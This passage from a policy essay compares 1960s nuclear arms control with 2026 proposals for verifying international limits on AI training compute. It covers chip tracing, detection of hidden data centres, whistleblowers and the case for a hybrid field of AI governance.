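Whether 0.059 is good enough depends on the treaty. If a data centre can perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations between two inspections, its owner could hide 5.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> of them. That is below a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> but nearly six times a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>.

Inspectors also have to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that climate simulations and financial models can draw power similarly, and that as of April 2026 nobody had published false alarm rates for methods that detect training from power use. Researchers have begun to collect the necessary data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses electrical recordings from newer chips during training, ordinary use and non-AI work, including training hidden inside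 declared ordinary use. The physicists' methods have directly reached at least this part of AI governance, as the paper also cites a review of how inspectors might confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead, either by testing for certain attributes or by comparing it with a known example.

### Finding the hidden chips

Records are the best starting point for finding hidden chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work well even if the limit on training were much lower.

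Chips sold before the treaty are a more serious problem. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It had matched only about 15 per cent to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace many of the others but still leave about a million chips, or 5 per cent, unaccounted for. This is Moch's problem of the hidden stockpile again, in the same proportion as in the example of the 1,000 nuclear weapons. A million is an upper bound, since many of these chips are probably spread among ordinary businesses. The chips will also age, but better algorithms will make old chips more useful to a cheat than they would otherwise be.

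Inspectors would then have to search for buildings. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above that size in its sample. It missed all four of the smaller ones, but four is too few to show exactly the size below which detection fails. The cooling units for 1,000 chips resemble those of a hotel or supermarket, and an installation of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

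Electricity records have the same problem, because aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power day and night. If the owner deliberately hides the site, even 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection. As the earlier table shows, 10,000 chips would exceed a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> in only a month. Finding hidden sites is therefore much harder than monitoring declared ones when the limit is low.

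### What people could reveal

Three of the checks that Baker and colleagues propose depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They need little new technology, so governments could start them soonest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests tracking key personnel and unusual payments. These ideas closely follow the records and nonphysical inspection that Feld described in 1960, including his census of specialists. Feld was also interested in lie detectors, which Baker and colleagues mention with a warning about abuse.

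*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would add monitoring of the chip repair trade and undercover operations in which officials pose as buyers or sellers of smuggled chips. It argues that whistleblowers would come forward because countries would sign such a treaty only if worry about AI were widespread. This argument is weak because a government that cheats can choose staff who are less worried, or who think the other side is cheating too, and can threaten the rest. Feld raised a similar objection to Melman's informants.

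Several of the six layers of checks that Baker and colleagues call "largely independent" could fail together. If the layers were fully independent and each had an even chance of exposing a violation, at least one would succeed about 98 per cent of the time. But a government that frightens its engineers weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, and sensors at declared sites don't help if the data centre is hidden. Inspectors might then depend almost entirely on intelligence agencies.

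### Who would have to do the work

Engineers and computer scientists can design the chips, taps and sensors. They can't settle all the other questions that inspectors would face.

| Specialists | Questions they would have to answer |
|---|---|
| Chip and security engineers | Could a factory build in a way to falsify the logs? How much work could a data centre hide within the error of its meters? |
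| Lawyers | When may inspectors enter a private building or copy a company's code? Who decides if the company objects? |
| Economists | How much more would it cost to train a model on many small sites than on one large one? What reward would bring a smuggler forward? |
| Regional specialists | Which Chinese or American officials would know about a secret site? Could their staff report it safely? |

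The current papers concentrate on the first row. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and listed their backgrounds as computer security, hardware, machine learning, AI policy and international relations, but not law, economics or regional studies. They sort their main open problems into hardware, computing and organisational problems. They leave others to decide which organisation should carry out the inspections and how countries should punish a violation.

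Koopmanschap and Barten also set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, though they acknowledge that these may block an agreement before the technical limits do. Omitting them is a sensible way to keep a paper short, but they are the subjects that occupied Sohn in 1960. Koopmanschap and Barten also assume that each government enforces the rules properly at home, and they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

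## The case for and against a hybrid field for AI governance

In a hybrid field of AI governance, people trained in different disciplines would work together on its engineering, legal, economic and diplomatic questions, and would share concepts, venues and career paths. Arms control became a hybrid field after 1960, and people who want something similar for AI often cite it.

Maas (2019) made an early version of the argument in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*. The article draws three lessons from nuclear weapons. Norms backed by institutions can slow the spread of a weapon. Organised communities of experts can initiate arms control. Many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", the failures that complex systems produce even when nobody does anything unusual, so promises of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate.

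Maas's lesson about experts draws on Adler's account of the ABM Treaty and shares its main weakness, since Soviet leaders may have had other reasons to give up missile defence. In the discussion of *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a study on the Effective Altruism Forum, its author suggests that the private talks, if they had any effect, led Soviet negotiators to propose extensive limits, but that the two governments might have reached the treaty anyway. A weaker form of the lesson still holds, which is that experts can make an agreement easier to reach, or better designed, without causing it.

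By 2026 people in both professions were calling for joint work. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), at an American government laboratory, addressed *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* to a leading machine learning conference. The European Leadership Network's *From Nuclear Stability to AI Safety* makes the converse argument, that AI governance urgently needs nuclear policy experts. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, complain of a "missing standing forum" where AI developers, governments and security experts could combine their partial views. In April 2026 their centre brought more than 100 such people to Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering.

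### Political choices inside technical ones

Suppose inspectors check the power readings of 1,000 data centres once a month, and their software wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest readings. They will get about 120 false alarms a year. If they raise the threshold for suspicion, they might get only 12, but their chance of catching a real violation might fall from 90 to 60 per cent. An engineer can work out how the false-alarm and detection rates are related, but the choice of threshold depends on how many visits the United States and China would each accept, and on how far a 60 per cent chance of being caught would deter either of them.

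During the test ban negotiations, a scientific correction about earthquakes turned into a dispute over inspectors on Soviet soil. This is good evidence that experts from different fields need to work together, but they can do so without founding a new discipline. Wohlstetter's team at RAND combined mathematics, economics and engineering years before anyone spoke of a field of arms control.

Human control of weapons is a current example. The organisers of the Asilomar meeting later published seven principles, one of which is that decisions to use nuclear weapons must remain under "meaningful human control". Fujimoto and Benz support human control by citing Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in September 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of five American missiles was a false alarm. But Petrov already distrusted the warning system, and an officer who has seen an AI system give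 correct warnings for years might not distrust it, which is one reason to take Maas's doubt seriously. Diplomats can agree on the phrase, but whether control is meaningful in practice depends on training, reaction times and what the officer sees on the screen.

A hybrid field also needs to include the right disciplines. No historian wrote for Daedalus, and in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* Gavin argues that the founders misread the history they relied on. They treated Pearl Harbor as an attack out of nowhere, although American diplomacy had already made war with Japan very likely. They blamed the First World War on mobilisation timetables, while most historians now stress deliberate political choices. People who apply nuclear history to AI can make the same kind of mistake. Fujimoto and Benz write that arms control has "demonstrably" made war less likely, which nobody has shown, though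 they later concede that their confidence in it may be misplaced.

### Being ready for an opening

Poor preparation hurt the American delegation to the 1958 surprise attack conference, whereas the test ban negotiators of 1963 had a draft treaty ready. Preparation only partly explains the quick result in 1963, since Kennedy and Khrushchev also wanted an agreement by then, but it let the negotiators use the opportunity.

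Starting early could matter for AI because an opening for an agreement may close before the groundwork is done. Suppose an opening has a 10 per cent chance of coming in any year and lasts one year, while the groundwork takes three. Governments that wait for an opening to begin the groundwork will miss it. If they begin now, they have about a 73 per cent chance (0.9<sup>3</sup>) of finishing before the first one comes.

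A finished plan can still fail if a government thinks it favors a rival. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some describe the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which governments seriously considered giving atomic technology to an international body. But the Soviet government saw the Baruch plan for such a body as a way to prolong the American monopoly. An AI agreement that froze one country's lead would probably meet the same objection.

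The signs in 2026 are mixed. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May. But that spring, negotiators at the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference removed every mention of AI from their draft text.

Researchers who work on verification disagree about how much their preparations could change. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a two-day workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley, California. Some participants thought that reliable verification would weaken the most common excuse for racing ahead, that the other side would cheat. Others replied that governments currently expect to gain more from AI than they risk, so being able to verify limits would not make them want limits. Both points are plausible, and verification matters most when a government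 already wants a limit but holds back because it distrusts its rival.

### Borrowed concepts

Shared concepts are supposed to let rivals discuss a danger without first settling their other disputes. Hatz finds that much of the writing on AI uses nuclear theory this way, as a language for describing competition. For example, a 2025 proposal called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" would have states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt.

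The strategy resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, so a government with well-protected missiles can wait. Sabotage, however, has to come before the rival's project succeeds, so a government that is unsure how far its rival has got has a reason to act early. Schelling wanted to remove this kind of pressure. The comparison is still useful because it makes this difference easy to state. Hatz similarly argues that, for the nuclear analogy in general, finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself useful.

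Two sides may use the same concept but draw opposite policies from it. During the arms talks of the 1970s, American negotiators suggested that mobile, less vulnerable missiles were good for stability. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile aimed at Western Europe, and Soviet officials could justify it by the American criteria. According to Gavin, the deployment helped bring on the last great crisis of the Cold War. A common definition of "AI stability" would not prevent such disputes, but American and Chinese experts who wrote one together might discover earlier where they disagreed.

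### A general-purpose technology in private hands

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Nobody expects one field to cover every problem that electricity causes, and the problems in a field ranging from automated hiring to missile warning would have little in common besides the word "AI". This is a strong objection to a single hybrid field for all of AI governance, but a weaker one to a field with a narrower subject, such as verifying limits on the most powerful systems.

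Fujimoto and Benz propose narrowing the subject to military AI. They expect computing power to be a better measure of danger there than it is for AI in general, and they suggest experiments to test this. But a government could train a model in a civilian data centre and then give it to the army. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles faced a similar problem, because the banned SS-20 missile looked from the outside like the permitted SS-25. They told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can yet distinguish a dangerous AI model from a harmless one as reliably.

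Private ownership of the technology may be a bigger change. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the American military often led technological change during the Cold War and now depends heavily on civilian companies. In 1962 the government could order the Defense Department to share its research with ACDA, even if the department was slow to obey, but it needs a law or an agreement to get research from a private company.

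After studying past arms control inspections, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues recommend in *Who Watches?* that governments start by overseeing AI laboratories while laying the groundwork for international institutions. A field that followed this advice would need more company lawyers and fewer diplomats than arms control did.

AI also changes faster than governments negotiate. Five years passed between the Conference of Experts and the partial test ban. If the computing power needed for a dangerous model halved every year, a limit that was right at the start of such talks would be 32 times too high at the end. Nuclear technology sometimes changed faster than diplomacy could follow too, as when the 1972 freeze on launchers didn't restrict multiple warheads. The speed of AI is a good reason to avoid fixed limits, but it also makes a standing group of experts more useful, since somebody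 has to revise the limits.

Some measures don't need a treaty. McNamara suggests that the great powers could take small reciprocal steps towards safer AI, using the method that Fromm borrowed from Osgood. Fujimoto and Benz discuss confidence-building measures, in which countries tell each other about their military AI without agreeing to limit it.

### Whether existing disciplines would be enough

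Security studies already has a well-developed theory of how rivals manage dangerous weapons. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that no other body of strategic thought matches nuclear deterrence theory, and that people who worry about AI and stability will continue to find much of value in it. Lawyers and safety engineers have also made progress without a new field. Some works in Hatz's review adapt the rule that the operator of a nuclear plant must show that its risks are below a set level. Others adapt the laws that make operators liable for accidents, or the system for reporting near misses in aviation.

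The experience of 1960 is a weaker precedent for a hybrid field of AI governance than it appears. The existing disciplines had left Wiesner with almost nothing to read on arms control, but they have already produced thousands of studies on AI governance. People who can use the results of several disciplines may be scarce, however.

A field with good access to government can also spread its mistakes. Gavin describes how John McNaughton, who had gone from Harvard to the Pentagon, applied Schelling's theory of coercion to North Vietnam. Bombing the North was supposed to send signals and change its government's incentives, but it failed disastrously. McNaughton might have supported bombing anyway, but the theory gave him a plan and a reason to expect it to work. Scattered specialists would have found it harder to get an untested idea adopted as policy, but also harder to get a good one adopted.

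### Matias on "safety" and "alignment"

In August 2026 Matias, who studies technology independently of the industry, read Wilson's history as a warning about AI. Experts in the nuclear debate could make "stability" mean whatever they needed at the time. Matias thinks "safety" and "alignment" (roughly, making an AI system do what people intend) may now be used in the same way. A company that can define these words can steer public debate and government policy. For example, if it defines safety as refusing to explain how to make weapons, it can report steady progress while its products harm people in other ways.

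Matias also advises asking how insiders got their positions and who gains from their claims. Matias's present-day parallels to Wilson's experts include technologists who say that only more development of dangerous systems can protect society. Predictions of catastrophe attract money and influence whether or not they are true. Nuclear experts had an unusual advantage here because nobody could check their forecasts against experience of nuclear war. *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, a study of how people discuss military AI and nuclear weapons, also argues that visions of catastrophe influence how governments try to regulate both.

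Matias applies the same test to independent evaluators, who want secure jobs in government, universities, nonprofits and auditing firms. That is fair, but if every position serves somebody's interests, we can't tell whether a position is right just by knowing whose interests it serves.

People in the field could reply by using measurements in place of the disputed words. An upper limit on how much computation a data centre could hide means the same thing whoever paid for the research, although people can still argue about how much is acceptable. They could also point to recommendations that would hurt the companies. A ceiling on training, for example, restricts development itself, so it is hard to describe as development without deployment. Someone whose main recommendation is more safety research inside the companies could not make this second reply.

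They could also disclose their contracts and anything they were not allowed to see, as Transluce's agreement with OpenAI permits. If criticized for speculating, they could answer that it makes no sense to wait for experience of a disaster that might happen only once. But unlike nuclear weapons, AI is in daily use, so researchers can measure many of its harms now and have less excuse to rely on forecasts alone.

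McNamara shares some of Matias's concern and considers AI experts closer to commercial interests than the scientists on government nuclear programmes were. But he also credits them with helping to persuade President Biden to replace voluntary guidelines with binding rules in October 2023. Biden's successor revoked those rules in January 2025.

### 1960 and 2026 compared

| | 1960 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
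| Who holds the secrets | The Atomic Energy Commission, the Defense Department and their contractors | AI companies, which let in a few assessors and can redact some of their findings |
| Who pays | Foundations for the conferences and books; military work for many of the experts | Foundations, governments and companies, in unknown proportions |
| What inspectors can count | Missiles, bombers and, less accurately, bomb material | Chips, electricity use and arithmetic operations |
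| Experts on the other side | Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences, with little sign of interest in technical arms control | A small AI safety community in China, with almost nobody working on treaty verification |
| Government client | The White House science advisers, then ACDA from 1961 | Institutes in Britain and the United States that test models but do not negotiate treaties |

The most important difference between arms control and AI governance is who controls access to secret information. Many of the founders of arms control had security clearances and knew facts they could not publish, but they answered, at least in principle, to a government that voters could remove. An assessor at an AI company depends on the company for access.

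Funding is harder to compare without published totals. Cankaya describes the verification field as tiny and short of money and talent. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, started the Berkeley workshop. Cankaya suggests Longview, which has invited proposals on verification hardware, as a possible funder for a start-up. If one or two such funders paid for most of the work, they would have great influence over which questions researchers studied, as the Ford Foundation could have had over the private talks with Soviet scientists.

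Chips are easier to count than dangerous abilities, but unlike nuclear material, they give off no radiation. Finished models can also be copied, so a company that deletes one may still have it elsewhere, which is not true of a destroyed missile. AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, reports that in past arms control, international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries inspecting each other did. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests, for example, has a network of 337 facilities, about twice as many as the Geneva experts proposed in 1958. This suggests relying mainly on continuous monitoring of data centres, with visits as a backup, although past practice does not show that the method would work for AI.

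The lack of Chinese counterparts need not rule out a hybrid field, since Doty's group began its talks with Soviet scientists when Moscow still showed little interest in technical arms control. But those talks took three years to arrange, and the Soviet participants had official standing. The Berkeley participants discussed when and how to invite Chinese researchers, and they could not tell whether Chinese companies' silence about AI risks reflected their views or their caution. Experts on China would help more with that question than additional chip engineers would.

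Shaw and colleagues report that several leading AI companies and multiple states support further Asilomar meetings. Supporting meetings takes less commitment than being a client, as ACDA was, because a client has to ask specific questions, pay for the answers and decide what to do with them.

### What form a field could take

The summer study of 1960 gave its participants time to work through unfinished ideas together, and they produced the basis of two books. Recent meetings on AI have been much shorter. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) describes a "research sprint" in which about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students spent two days with data on past agreements. The Asilomar and Berkeley meetings also lasted two days. Twenty people meeting for six weeks would have 600 working days between them, compared with 200 for the 100 people at Asilomar,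 and they could do calculations between arguments. A new summer study would need a sponsor, and companies willing to release their engineers and let them speak freely.

Members of the Harvard–MIT seminar met regularly, and several soon took their ideas into government. The seminar benefited from having both universities in one city, whereas an AI seminar would have to connect engineers in California with officials in Washington and, ideally, researchers in China. Shaw and colleagues plan a second Asilomar conference for April 2027, with the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research and a Berkeley laboratory as partners. A yearly conference can keep people in touch but is too infrequent for them to criticise one another's drafts. A successful seminar would also have to answer Horowitz's objection to unaccountable experts, perhaps by publishing its papers and its members' outside income.

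University centres gave arms control careers, training and a specialised journal, but not until the 1970s. Similar centres for AI governance would have to compete with AI companies for staff. Shaw and colleagues describe the pool of qualified people as "shallow", and some companies are already hiring from it. The centres would also need to promote people for joint work that fits no single department. They would be too slow to help with an agreement next year, but over a decade they would be the best answer to Matias, because people with secure university jobs can more easily refuse a company's money or publish results it dislikes.

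An agency gives a field money and a place in government decisions. ACDA had trouble with slow departments and a hostile White House, so an AI agency would need a legal right to company records, staff who can interpret them, and some protection from sudden purges. It would also need a more realistic goal than complete disarmament, which ACDA studied at first.

Of the four, a summer study would be the cheapest way to find out whether a hybrid field is worth having. Engineers, lawyers, economists and specialists on China could spend six weeks on a single problem, such as what inspectors should do when a data centre's power use does not match its declared work. If they produced separate chapters, like those in the Daedalus issue, the existing disciplines could probably manage with occasional meetings. A procedure that none of them could have written alone would give universities a better reason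 to create permanent jobs in a hybrid field.
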